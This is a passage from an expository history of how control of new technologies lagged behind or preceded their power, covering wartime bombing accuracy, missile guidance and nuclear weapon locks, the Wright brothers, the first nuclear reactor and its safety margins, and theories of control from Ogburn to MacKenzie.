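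Earlier that month, however, the public had read of great damage at Essen and other towns, with widespread fires left burning, in the newspaper report *Blazing Inferno in Ruhr Arms Works*. Even within the air force, a headquarters that took crews' reports at face value could not tell good bombing from bad, and so had little reason to demand better navigation.

### From factories to towns

British planners had assumed that bombs would miss by 300 yards on average. At that error, they expected 400 bombs aimed at an oil plant to produce about 31 hits. At 600 yards the expected number fell to about 14, and at 1,000 yards to 6. If crews relied on navigation alone and their bombs fell somewhere within a three-mile square, the expected number was less than one.

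Even with errors of this size, crews might hit a town. In September 1941 the Air Staff proposed to destroy 43 German towns, home to 15 million people, with 4,000 heavy bombers. The plan assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft would attack the target, so the force would have to set out with 75,000 tons of bombs each month to drop 18,750 tons on the towns. Churchill pointed out that perfect accuracy would be worth a fourfold increase in the force. In February 1942 a new directive made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of the bombing.

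Britain had reasons besides inaccuracy for bombing cities. It had few other ways to attack Germany, the Air Staff believed that bombing could break civilian morale, and German raids on British cities had weakened objections to doing the same. The War Cabinet had approved an attack on the centre of Mannheim eight months before Butt reported. His findings removed the main alternative, which was to keep aiming at particular factories and railway yards at night.

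They also made better navigation urgent. Gee, a radio aid that came into general use in 1942, let a navigator fix his position from the timing of signals sent from Britain. Even a good fix placed the aircraft only within a diamond three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide, according to the Government of Canada's *The Crucible of War, 1939-1945*. In April 1942, 69 aircraft bombed Cologne using only Gee, and some of the bombs fell ten miles away.

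The Government of Canada's history also records a later raid on Berlin in which only five of the 468 bombing photographs that analysts could plot were within three miles of the aiming point. The raid still destroyed 2,115 houses and thirteen industrial works, so a commander who counted ruined buildings could call it a success. Allied bombing killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians during the war.

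### The Norden bombsight

American air commanders expected to avoid this by attacking in daylight with the Norden bombsight, which combined a gyroscope-stabilized telescope with a mechanical calculator. The bombardier adjusted the sight until its crosshairs stayed on the target. The device used those adjustments and the aircraft's height and airspeed to calculate where to release the bombs, and it could steer the aircraft there through the autopilot. Its promoters said it could put a bomb in a pickle barrel from 20,000 feet.

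In combat over Europe, only about 20% of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's study of the results. A circle with that radius covers 72 acres. Accuracy improved during the war, reaching 70% in the best month, February 1945. American bombing was far more accurate than British night bombing in 1941, but not nearly accurate enough to hit a pickle barrel.

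The sight worked only if the bombardier could see the target, and cloud or smoke often hid it. The aircraft also had to fly straight while anti-aircraft guns fired at it. Bombers flew in large formations for protection and often dropped their bombs when the leader did, so even if the leader aimed perfectly, the bombs fell over an area as wide as the formation. The sight also could not measure the winds between the aircraft and the ground.

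Over Japan, cloud and high-altitude winds of well over 100 miles an hour made it hard for American crews to bomb accurately, even with the Norden bombsight. The Americans also turned to bombing whole cities. In March 1945 the crews' commander, Curtis LeMay, sent them in low at night to burn Tokyo with incendiary bombs, and they killed some 100,000 people.

That August the bombardier over Hiroshima used a Norden sight, and the atomic bomb exploded about 800 feet from its aiming point. The Nagasaki bomb missed by well over a mile, but each bomb destroyed much of the city it was dropped on.

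### Explosive power in place of aim

The blast energy of a nuclear weapon spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance, so the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power, or *yield*. Doubling the destructive radius takes about eight times the yield. Against a small, strongly built target such as a missile silo, halving the typical miss distance is about as effective as multiplying the yield by eight.

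If the errors scatter evenly in every direction, the chance of destroying the target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((L/M)²)

L is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and M is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. Suppose one megaton destroys a particular silo from 500 metres:

| Yield (megatons) | Typical miss, M (metres) | Destructive radius, L (metres) | Chance of destruction |
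|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 16% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 64 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 94% |
| 1 | 250 | 500 | 94% |

The 64-megaton warhead would be more powerful than any bomb ever exploded, while the one-megaton warhead achieves the same by landing closer.

Early intercontinental missiles needed the extra yield because small errors in flight caused large misses. Their guidance measured the missile's acceleration and corrected its path only while the engines burned. After that the warhead fell freely. An error of one foot per second in its speed when the engines shut off, out of more than 20,000, could move the point of impact by about a mile.

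The American Titan II of 1963 carried a warhead of about nine megatons, and published estimates put its typical miss at around a kilometre. The MX missile of 1986 carried warheads of about 0.3 megatons and typically missed by around a tenth of the Titan II's distance. Its destructive radius was about a third as large, so its ratio L/M was about three times as high. Engineers gained this accuracy with better gyroscopes, accelerometers and maps of the earth's gravity. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that they did so because particular organisations wanted it, not because greater accuracy was inevitable.

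The total yield of the American stockpile fell from about 20,000 megatons in 1960 to about 5,000 in the mid-1980s. Much of the decline came from retiring the largest bombs carried by aircraft, so improved accuracy explains only part of it. Accuracy had always mattered less against cities, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki missed their aiming points and still devastated both cities.

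### Locks on nuclear weapons

Making a missile more accurate does not stop the wrong person from firing it. Armed forces want a nuclear weapon to work whenever the proper authority orders it and never otherwise, but measures that serve one aim can harm the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer from firing a weapon may also stop a loyal one whose superiors died before sending the code.

Until the early 1960s the United States protected its nuclear weapons mainly by posting guards, requiring two people to act together, and, in the earliest years, storing the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb. These measures gave weaker protection in Europe, where allied aircraft stood ready, loaded with American bombs. Members of a congressional committee who visited the bases in 1960 found that in some places a single American sentry with a rifle was the only barrier between an allied pilot and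 a usable weapon.

President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, almost seventeen years after Hiroshima. Each lock, called a *permissive action link*, blocks a step needed to arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

The American military adopted launch codes unevenly. Its missile submarines did not need an externally supplied code to launch until the 1990s, partly because a submerged submarine might not receive one in time. Instead, several crew members had to act together. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which would have meant that they restrained almost nobody who worked with the missiles. The Air Force has disputed his claim.

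A lock can prevent a launch but cannot stop a missile already in flight. Commanders can recall a bomber on its way to a target, but the United States does not fit its deployed ballistic missiles with a device for destroying them in flight by remote signal. It does fit one to missiles it launches in tests. One objection to putting it on deployed missiles is that an enemy who discovered the signal could use it to stop an authorised attack.

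## Aircraft and nuclear reactors: control designed before power, 1899 to 1942

Steam engines, naval guns and bombers entered service before their operators could direct them well. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear reactor, however, had usable controls before they turned on the power.

### Balance before engines

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, had spent two seasons flying gliders by the autumn of 1901. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) divided the problem of flight into three parts: wings that could carry the machine, an engine that could drive it, and a way to balance and steer it in the air. He thought inventors had largely solved the first two, and said that once someone solved the third, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had already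 lifted itself and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour, but it failed because nobody could balance or steer it.

The engineer Octave Chanute, who introduced the lecture, gave figures that support Wright's point about engines. Fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and builders had since reduced this to 10. Wright estimated that a flying machine would need a six-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds, and engines already existed that weighed about half as much per horsepower.

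Wilbur Wright was too confident about wings. The brothers' 1901 glider produced barely a third of the lift he had calculated from published tables, and they spent part of the following winter testing small model wings in a wind tunnel. They had started with the problem of control, but wing design was also unsolved.

### Kites, gliders and then an engine

An aircraft can turn about three axes. In *pitch* its nose rises or falls, in *roll* one wing rises and the other drops, and in *yaw* the nose swings left or right. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made some 2,000 glides in the 1890s, kept his balance by shifting his body. He had to keep his weight under the point where the lift acted, and that point moved whenever the wind or the angle of the wing changed.

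Shifting the pilot's weight gives less control as the machine gets heavier. The 1901 glider weighed 100 pounds and its pilot 140, so if he moved one foot, their combined centre of gravity moved 140/240 of a foot, or seven inches. The Wrights' powered machine of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. The same movement would have shifted its centre of gravity by just over two inches, so adding an engine would have taken away most of Lilienthal's control.

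The Wrights changed the shape of the aircraft instead. The pilot controlled pitch by curving a small surface in front of the wings up or down, and roll by twisting the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The brothers first tested the twisting in 1899 on a kite five feet across, controlled by cords from the ground. In 1900 they flew a full-size glider, mostly as a kite. Wilbur reckoned that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and he had hoped to practise for hours at a time on a tethered machine, but the wings produced too little lift. The brothers glided freely for about two minutes in total that season.

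The Wright brothers' larger glider of 1901 was at first hard to hold level. The pilot had to move the front surface through its full range, although a quarter of that movement had given better control the year before. The brothers removed the upper wing, flew it alone as a kite, and saw that at small angles the lift moved backwards along the wing, not forwards as they had expected. The front surface was therefore adding to disturbances it was supposed to oppose. They flattened the curve of the wings, and the glider again responded to small movements of the front surface.

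The brothers solved yaw last. Twisting the wings gave one wing more lift but also more drag, which swung the nose the wrong way. In 1902 they added a fixed tail and then made it movable so the pilot could counter the swing. After several hundred glides that autumn, they built an engine of about 12 horsepower. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

The Wright brothers still had poor control of their aircraft in 1903. It kept pitching up and down, and they worked on it for nearly two more years before they could circle a field for half an hour. They had enough control to survive the first flights, and they learned the rest by flying under power.

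### Lilienthal and Langley

Lilienthal died in August 1896 after his glider fell. He is a poor example of someone who put power before control, because gravity powered his glider and Wright credited him as the first to understand that balance was the first problem to solve. Wright also conceded that weak construction, rather than poor control, might have killed both Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, an English engineer whose similar glider collapsed in the air.

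Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, is a better contrast. In 1896 his unmanned steam-driven models flew steadily for more than half a mile. For the full-size version, his assistant Charles Manly developed a 52-horsepower engine, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights'. The machine had a rudder and a movable tail, but it relied on the upward slant of its wings for balance in roll. Manly had no practice flying when a catapult on a houseboat launched him over the Potomac River in October 1903. The machine fell into the water, and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Manly survived both crashes.

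Langley's machine probably broke up or caught on its launcher, and it was never in the air long enough for the steering to matter, so neglect of control probably does not explain his failure. With a stronger frame and the same controls, it might have flown in calm weather. Langley had plenty of power, but he went straight from unmanned models to a piloted launch. Each mistake therefore wrecked the machine, while the Wrights could correct theirs in a few days on a sandhill.

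### The pile under the stands

On 2 December 1942, physicists led by Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The reactor was a heap of graphite blocks containing lumps of uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The *reproduction factor*, k, is the number of neutrons in each generation for every one in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. When k is exactly 1, the pile is *critical* and the reaction continues at a steady rate.

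The operators controlled k with strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Fermi (1952) reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that any one strip could keep the pile below critical.

The physicists had already built thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). As they stacked the final one, they measured the neutron intensity at its centre, A, and calculated R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. At the critical size A would grow without limit, so R²/A would fall to zero. The last column below shows where a straight line through each measurement and the one above it would reach zero.

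| Layers built | A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Forecast critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The early forecasts erred on the safe side by predicting that the reactor would become critical sooner than it did. Fermi predicted this would happen at about the 56th layer, and the builders stopped at the 57th.

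They had several ways to stop the reaction. An electromagnetic catch held each safety rod outside the pile against the pull of a weight. If the neutron intensity passed a set limit, the catch released and the weight pulled the rod in, which took about two seconds. The catches depended on a circuit called the "SCRAM" line, and a break anywhere in it sent in all the rods. Westinghouse's automatic train brake had worked on the same principle. The Department of Energy also describes an emergency rod, "Zip", tied to the balcony by a rope that the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut with an axe. Three men above the pile had a cadmium solution to pour over it. Each group rehearsed its part.

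That morning a safety rod slammed in unexpectedly because its limit was set too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In the afternoon the reaction sustained itself and reached about half a watt. According to the Department of Energy's account, Fermi ended the run by ordering "Zip" in, but in his own report he wrote that the automatic safety device ended it.

### The neutrons that arrive late

The number of neutrons n after t seconds is

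n(t) = n(0) × e^(t/T), where T = ℓ/(k − 1)

Here ℓ is the average time between one generation and the next, and T, the *reactor period*, is the time in which the reaction grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Suppose k is 1.001 and ℓ is 0.0001 seconds, a typical value for a water-cooled reactor. The period is then a tenth of a second, too short for any operator or mechanical rod to keep up. BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, calculates that a reactor running at one megawatt would reach 22,000 megawatts one second later if nothing else intervened.

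Fortunately, some of the neutrons are late. About 99.35% appear at the moment of fission. The other 0.65% come from the fragments of the split nuclei, after an average delay of about 12.8 seconds. BYU's *Lecture 17 notes*, from a university course on reactors, give the average generation time as

ℓ + βτ = 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.8 = 0.0833 seconds

where β is the delayed fraction and τ the average delay. The delayed neutrons make each generation more than 800 times as long:

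| | Without delayed neutrons | With delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Average generation time | 0.0001 seconds | 0.0833 seconds |
| Reactor period, T | 0.1 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Growth in two seconds | 485 million times | 2.4% |

The two seconds in the last row is how long the Chicago safety rods took to go in. The averaged formula slightly underestimates how fast the power rises. A sudden rise in k to 1.001 would also cause a quick initial jump in power of nearly a fifth, and treating the faster and slower delayed neutrons separately gives a period of a little under a minute, which is still slow enough for an operator to follow.

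The prompt generation time, by contrast, makes little difference. *CANDU Fundamentals*, a 2004 training text for Canadian heavy-water reactors, gives 0.001 seconds, ten times the figure used here. That would lengthen the first period in the table to one second and the second period to only 84 seconds.

With all the control strips removed, the Chicago pile's reproduction factor, k, was about 1.0006, and the intensity of the reaction doubled roughly every minute. Fermi found it "rather easy" to hold the level steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two. His colleagues had built an automatic regulator, but they rarely used it because hand control worked so well.

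This margin exists only while k − 1 is smaller than the delayed fraction. Beyond that point the reactor is *prompt critical*, meaning that the immediate neutrons sustain the growth without the delayed ones. An atomic bomb depends on this. At Chicago, k could exceed 1 by at most 0.0006, less than a tenth of the delayed fraction, so even pulling out every strip could not have made the pile prompt critical. Delayed neutrons occur naturally, but the builders had to stop adding layers in time to stay within the margin they provide.

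### Why control came first

In both cases a failure of control would have hurt the builders at once. The Wrights flew their own machines. Fermi's team stood on a balcony in the same room as the pile, in the middle of a city, and according to the Nuclear Museum they could not be sure they could control the reaction. By comparison, the officers who planned Britain's night bombing did not have to fly in the bombers. But personal danger did not guarantee good control. Lilienthal and Pilcher also flew their own gliders, and both died in crashes.

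Builders also could not sell a slow, badly controlled aircraft while they worked on a better one, because it would be almost useless. An aircraft that cannot balance crashes within seconds, whereas a fleet that misses with 97% of its shells can still win a battle, and a mill can still weave cloth with an engine whose speed fluctuates. Wright pointed out that a boat built for 1,000 horsepower would still move at four miles an hour on one horsepower, but a flying machine with too little power would not leave the ground.

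Prior knowledge helped the physicists more than it helped the Wrights. Researchers in Washington had reported delayed neutrons in early 1939, nearly four years before the Chicago experiment, and Fermi's team had measured k for its materials in smaller piles. Even so, the group that built the controls made them elaborate because it did not know how the pile would behave. The Wrights began with tables that overstated lift and a mistaken idea of how it moved along the wing. They could recover from these errors because they tested their controls on kites and gliders. The physicists had a similar advantage because their earlier piles were too small to run away. The opportunity to test was not enough by itself, since navies could have tested their aim just as readily but for years practised on easy targets.

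The remaining condition was time to react. The Wrights had no equivalent of delayed neutrons to provide it, but they chose a place where mistakes were less dangerous. They glided low over sand into a strong wind, which cut their speed over the ground to between 10 and 15 miles an hour. Twice in 1901 their glider lost all forward speed in the air. Lilienthal's had often done the same and then dived, but the Wrights' settled flat on the sand both times.

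### How later reactors lost the margin

Once a reactor is prompt critical, a person has no time to intervene. In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a reaction with an excess of 0.012 and a generation time of 60 millionths of a second grows by a factor of 485 million in a tenth of a second. Some research reactors go past this point on purpose, in short pulses, but their fuel slows the reaction as it heats up.

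In January 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, lifted the central control rod about 20 inches by hand during maintenance that called for lifting it about four. The reactor became prompt critical, and the explosion killed all three men present. Its designers had let a single rod control far more reactivity than the delayed neutron fraction.

At Chernobyl in April 1986, the operators were running a test at low power with nearly all the control rods out. In that reactor design, k rose as the cooling water boiled away. The rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends, which briefly raised k in the bottom of the core as the rods went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods needed about 18 seconds to enter fully, but the power surged within a few seconds. The shutdown probably helped cause the surge.

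A reactor can still be dangerous after its control rods stop the chain reaction, because fission fragments go on giving off heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the rods stopped the reaction, but the cores melted because they lost cooling. Chicago Pile-1, running at half a watt, needed no cooling system.

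## Explanations from sociology and philosophy, 1922 to 1990

Between 1922 and 1990, several sociologists and philosophers looked for a general explanation of why new technologies so often become powerful before people can control them. They disagreed, partly because they meant different things by control.

### Laws that arrive late

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its best-known name, *cultural lag*, in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material culture. The lag is the time between a change in material culture and the change it requires in adaptive culture.

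Ogburn thought machines would usually change first because inventions build on one another. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that the number of possible new combinations grows with the number of existing things. Ten devices make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. He argued that customs and institutions meet obstacles to change that machines do not. If invention kept speeding up, lags would accumulate, perhaps until a revolution removed many of them at once.

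His main test was compensation for American workers hurt in industrial accidents. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue for negligence. The employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless himself, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's fault. In one New York study of 902 temporarily disabled workers, 397 received nothing. Compensation laws made payment almost automatic. No state had a general law of this kind in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states did by January 1922.

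Ogburn dated the need for compensation laws by estimating how many people had been dying at work. In 1870 about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. At the 1913 death rate of roughly one per thousand, 3,500 of them would have died in 1870. He concluded that the states had needed the laws by some point between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had them by about 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

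A count of statutes shows when that period ended, but dating its start requires a judgement about when a law was needed. If the earliest practical date was the 1880s, when Germany passed its compensation act, the lag was about thirty years. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective, and attributes its long survival to the fact that it let social scientists take sides while appearing only to measure.

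Ogburn's own evidence shows another weakness in the compensation case. English and American courts developed the employers' defences from 1837 onwards, as industry was growing, so the law did change along with the machines, in a way that suited employers. Calling this a lag attributes to slowness what was partly a victory for employers.

Ogburn allowed that people might work out an adaptation before machines changed, if they could plan and predict well enough. The builders of Chicago Pile-1 later met that condition.

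### Keeping track of trains

James Beniger was more interested in how institutions catch up. In 1986 he described control as influence towards a chosen goal, which requires information about what is happening and a way of acting on it. Steam moved goods and people faster, but the information needed to manage them still moved slowly. He called this a *crisis of control* and the response to it the *control revolution*.

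One of his examples is the Western Railroad, which ran from Worcester, Massachusetts, towards Albany, New York. Trains ran in both directions on a single track. Two trains approaching each other, each at 20 miles an hour, cover the last mile between them in 90 seconds, and before railways used the telegraph, no message could overtake a train to warn its crew. In October 1841, two passenger trains collided head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen.

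The company reduced the danger with people and paperwork, without needing a new machine. It divided the line into sections, made particular managers responsible for each, and gave conductors detailed timetables and rules for meeting other trains. A change to the timetable could take effect only after feedback to headquarters confirmed that everyone concerned had received and understood it.

Beniger regarded bureaucracy itself as a control technology. A standard form records only the few facts a manager needs, so one office can supervise many more events. He found similar crises and solutions in factories, wholesale trade and advertising, and he treated punched cards and computers as later stages of the same development.

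The historian Richard John criticised Beniger's argument in a 1988 review titled "Out of Control". John's later work on the American post office casts doubt on Beniger's chronology. By 1831 the post office had more than 8,000 postmasters and a central administration that coordinated mail across the country, so a large bureaucracy handling information existed before steam railways could have created the need for one. Beniger could reply that mail travelling at the speed of a horse was easier to manage than trains.

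A harder problem for his account is that people can leave a remedy unused even in a crisis, as happened on the railways. British companies left automatic brakes off many trains for years after they could buy them. His theory that the need for control produces the means does not easily explain this delay.

### Changing course while it is cheap

The Western Railroad's managers learned of their mistake from a single collision and could soon change their rules. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge asked what to do about mistakes that take decades to appear. Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's answer and its difficulties in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*.

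Collingridge's *dilemma of control* is that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change is slow and expensive. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could predict its effects on air quality and social life. When those effects became clear, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Groups also acquire an interest in keeping things as they are, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how they obstruct late attempts at control.

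Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to make decisions they could correct. Mistakes in such decisions would be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to undo. The Wrights' glider flights met these conditions because a bad landing revealed the error at once and the repairs took days. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he thought made a technology hard to correct: long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied these tests to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

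Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,000 more megawatts. It can build one large power station for £1,000 million, or ten small ones in succession for £120 million each. The figures are invented:

| Extra demand | Cost of one large station | Cost of small stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts, as forecast | £1,000 million | £1,200 million |
| 300 megawatts | £1,000 million | £360 million |

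The flexibility of small stations costs £200 million if the forecast is right and saves £640 million if it is wrong. If p is the chance of the lower demand, their expected cost is £(1,200 − 840p) million, so they are cheaper on average when p is more than about 24%.

Croy's main objection is that the company has to know something about p to tell how much correctability is worth buying, but Collingridge said that people cannot predict well when a technology is new. Someone in 1908 could not have priced a system for monitoring pollution that nobody foresaw. Urgency may also justify a less flexible choice, as in the search for a cure for a deadly disease.

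Collingridge thought that one could judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it would interact with its surroundings. He was partly right, since the company can see that a large station takes years to build and is useless if demand doesn't appear, even without knowing how likely that is. The company can therefore tell which choice is easier to correct, but not whether that flexibility is worth an extra £200 million. Croy more modestly advises pursuing several designs when knowledge is poor and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

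Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In what Collingridge called the *hedging circle*, planners who fear shortages assume high growth in demand and build to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the original forecast looks sound.

The history of leaded petrol shows that people can fail to act early even when they have been warned of a danger. American companies began selling it in 1923. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, and doctors warned of a danger to the public. But research on lead came to depend heavily on one scientist, Robert Kehoe, and Genus and Stirling note that his findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Some people had good reason to act while a change would have been cheap, and the United States was still able to make the change after it had become expensive, finally banning leaded petrol for road vehicles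 in 1996.

### What people can make but not imagine

People may also be unmoved by a correct forecast. The philosopher Günther Anders, who fled Germany in 1933 and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, made this the central theme of a 1956 book. He used the term *Promethean gap*, after the Titan of Greek myth who gave fire to humans, for the difference between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for.

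Anders thought that some human faculties can stretch further than others. People can make a bomb a thousand times more powerful, but they cannot feel a thousand times more grief or fear. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists the gaps Anders identified between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body. His chief example was the hydrogen bomb. Its designers could calculate how large an area it would destroy, but he thought no one could adequately picture or mourn the result.

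Anders also described *Promethean shame*, a feeling of inferiority to machines that leads people to defer to them. He illustrated it with a story about a Korean War decision that was supposedly referred to a computer. In Fuchs's retelling, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, the machine received only information that could be expressed in numbers, so deaths and ruined countries became entries in a calculation of profit and loss. Whether or not the story is true, it describes a failure to specify the goal, because an operator who leaves out what cannot be counted has not asked for what he wants.

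Dawsey objects, from a Marxist position, that Anders blames a weakness shared by all human beings and so loses sight of capitalism, competition and class. Particular governments ordered hydrogen bombs and particular firms built them. Anders's answer was that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class problem of the atom bomb from a working-class one. That is fair about the victims, since a bomb kills people of both classes, but it does not show that everyone had an equal part in the decision to build it.

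The theory is also hard to test, because Anders offered no way to measure how much a person can imagine. No government used a nuclear weapon in war in the half-century after Nagasaki, which would be surprising if the gap made people simply indifferent to nuclear war. People may be able to act on a danger they cannot fully picture. *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) draws a related conclusion from his work, that people can exercise and develop their moral imagination.

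### Goals that follow the machinery

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Winner (1977) questioned an assumption shared by Collingridge and Anders, that people have purposes of their own which technology may serve badly. He used his title as a label for the many claims that technology has escaped human direction, and he knew the idea sounds bizarre. His own version does not require machines to have wills. He used "system" to mean a large organisation together with its equipment and the people who run it.

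In Winner's account, a large system depends on suppliers, customers and laws that its managers do not control. Because so much money and equipment is at stake, the managers try to make these more predictable. An independent public that can change its mind about what the system is for also creates uncertainty, so they try to influence the public as well. Winner called the outcome *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the available means.

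He gave examples of each step. Companies replaced bargaining in the market with long-term contracts or bought their suppliers. Industries came to dominate the commissions that regulated them. Advertisers encouraged people to want what factories could already make. After the moon landings, NASA proposed new missions partly because it wanted to keep its skilled workforce together.

Reverse adaptation can also happen without any campaign. American colleges selected students using multiple-choice tests that did not measure writing, and officials of the testing organisation reported teachers' fears that schools would therefore stop valuing writing. Suppose a school scores 60 out of 100 on everything it originally wanted to teach and 90 on the test. If it adopts the test as its goal, its shortfall drops from 40 points to 10, even though no pupil has learned anything more. A steerability gap can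 close in the same way when users lower or change their wishes to match what the system gives them.

Winner quoted the economist Seymour Melman's objection to such theories: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman thought blaming a weapons system distracts from the officials who run it and so makes reform harder. Winner accepted that this criticism made sense and that his own approach was one-sided. He still thought it worth asking whether new people in charge would behave differently, given that they would inherit the same factories, contracts and payrolls.

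Events in the field he drew his examples from suggest that outsiders can sometimes defeat a large system, even though its managers have strong reasons to defend it and considerable means of doing so. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, despite the jobs that depended on it. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975.

### Who wanted accurate missiles

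Each of these theories describes a tendency, but readers can easily take them together as a law that power grows by itself and control follows late. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, is a good test of that law because the technology seemed to have a natural direction. American missiles became steadily more accurate for thirty years, and many people assumed this was inevitable.

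MacKenzie found that at each stage somebody had to want greater accuracy and persuade others to pay for it. In the 1940s some physicists doubted that a vehicle could navigate using only instruments inside it, because such instruments cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pursued the idea with military money, and in 1953 its equipment guided an aircraft from Massachusetts to Los Angeles. The Air Force could also steer its first long-range missiles by radio from the ground, but it came to prefer self-contained guidance largely because an enemy could jam the radio signal or destroy the station, so accuracy alone did not settle the choice.

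The armed services also wanted different levels of accuracy. The Air Force intended to attack military targets, including missile silos, so it pressed for greater accuracy. The Navy designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, mainly to threaten cities, which required only moderate accuracy. It did not deploy a missile that could reliably destroy silos until 1990, after years of argument about whether it should have one.

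Airlines, which were outside the arms race, adopted navigation equipment related to that in missiles, and its error settled at around one nautical mile per hour of flight. That was good enough for an airliner, so manufacturers competed on reliability and price instead. If accuracy improved by its own momentum, it should have kept improving in airliners too.

MacKenzie suggested that a technology's supposedly natural path can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and officials who expect missiles to become more accurate invest in making them so, and the results confirm the expectation. He also noticed that the officials who used the accuracy figures without having produced them were the most certain of them. The engineers who produced the figures from tests knew their weaknesses, and outside critics distrusted them. Bomber Command's headquarters had similarly put too much trust in its crews'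 reports.

His account does not show that governments were free to choose otherwise. Two rivals who each fear the other's missiles may both feel compelled to improve their own, and this pressure could produce steady improvement even if no law of technology required it. Wanting control is also not enough to obtain it. In 1940, Bomber Command wanted to hit oil plants but had no way to find them in the dark.

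According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, most scholars now accept this kind of explanation, in which social choices shape technology. The cases from 1788 onwards also fit it better than they fit an inner law. Reactors and aircraft had controls first. In missiles, control improved relative to power, since greater accuracy let the United States use smaller warheads. Where control came late, the delay ranged from a few months for the Western Railroad's rules to decades for brakes on goods trains. The delay depended on who suffered from the errors, who would have to pay, and whether anyone could find a method.

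A weaker generalisation still holds, which is that some delay in control is likely with any new technology. Operators often discover what they need to control only by using a machine, as engine builders did when governors began to make engine speed oscillate. But this does not show how long the delay will last.

### Directing, foreseeing and agreeing

People who call a technology uncontrollable may mean that its operators cannot direct it, that nobody can foresee its effects, or that people cannot agree on what to do with it. Any of these can be true without the others:

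| | Could operators direct it? | Could people foresee its main effects? | Did people agree on its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill engine with a hunting governor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motor car in 1908 | Yes | No | Mostly |
| MX missile in 1986 | Yes | Mostly | No |

The mill owner knew what speed he wanted and could see he was not getting it. The driver of 1908 could steer and stop, but could not know what millions of cars would do to the air. The MX missile was accurate and its destructive power was well understood, but Americans disagreed about whether it would prevent a war or provoke one, and Congress halved the planned force to 50.

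Beniger's railway is mainly a case of people failing to direct a technology. Collingridge wrote about foresight, and Anders about people who can foresee an effect but cannot respond to it as they should. Ogburn's injured workers and Winner's industries are mostly cases of disagreement, because some people gained from arrangements that hurt others.

The distinction matters because each problem calls for different evidence and a different remedy. A count of hits shows whether gunners can aim, but not whether they should be firing. Better steering would not have helped the driver of 1908 learn about smog. No improvement in factory machinery could have settled whether the employer or the injured worker's family should bear the cost of an accident.

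## Computers too fast or too complex for their operators, 1948 to 2012

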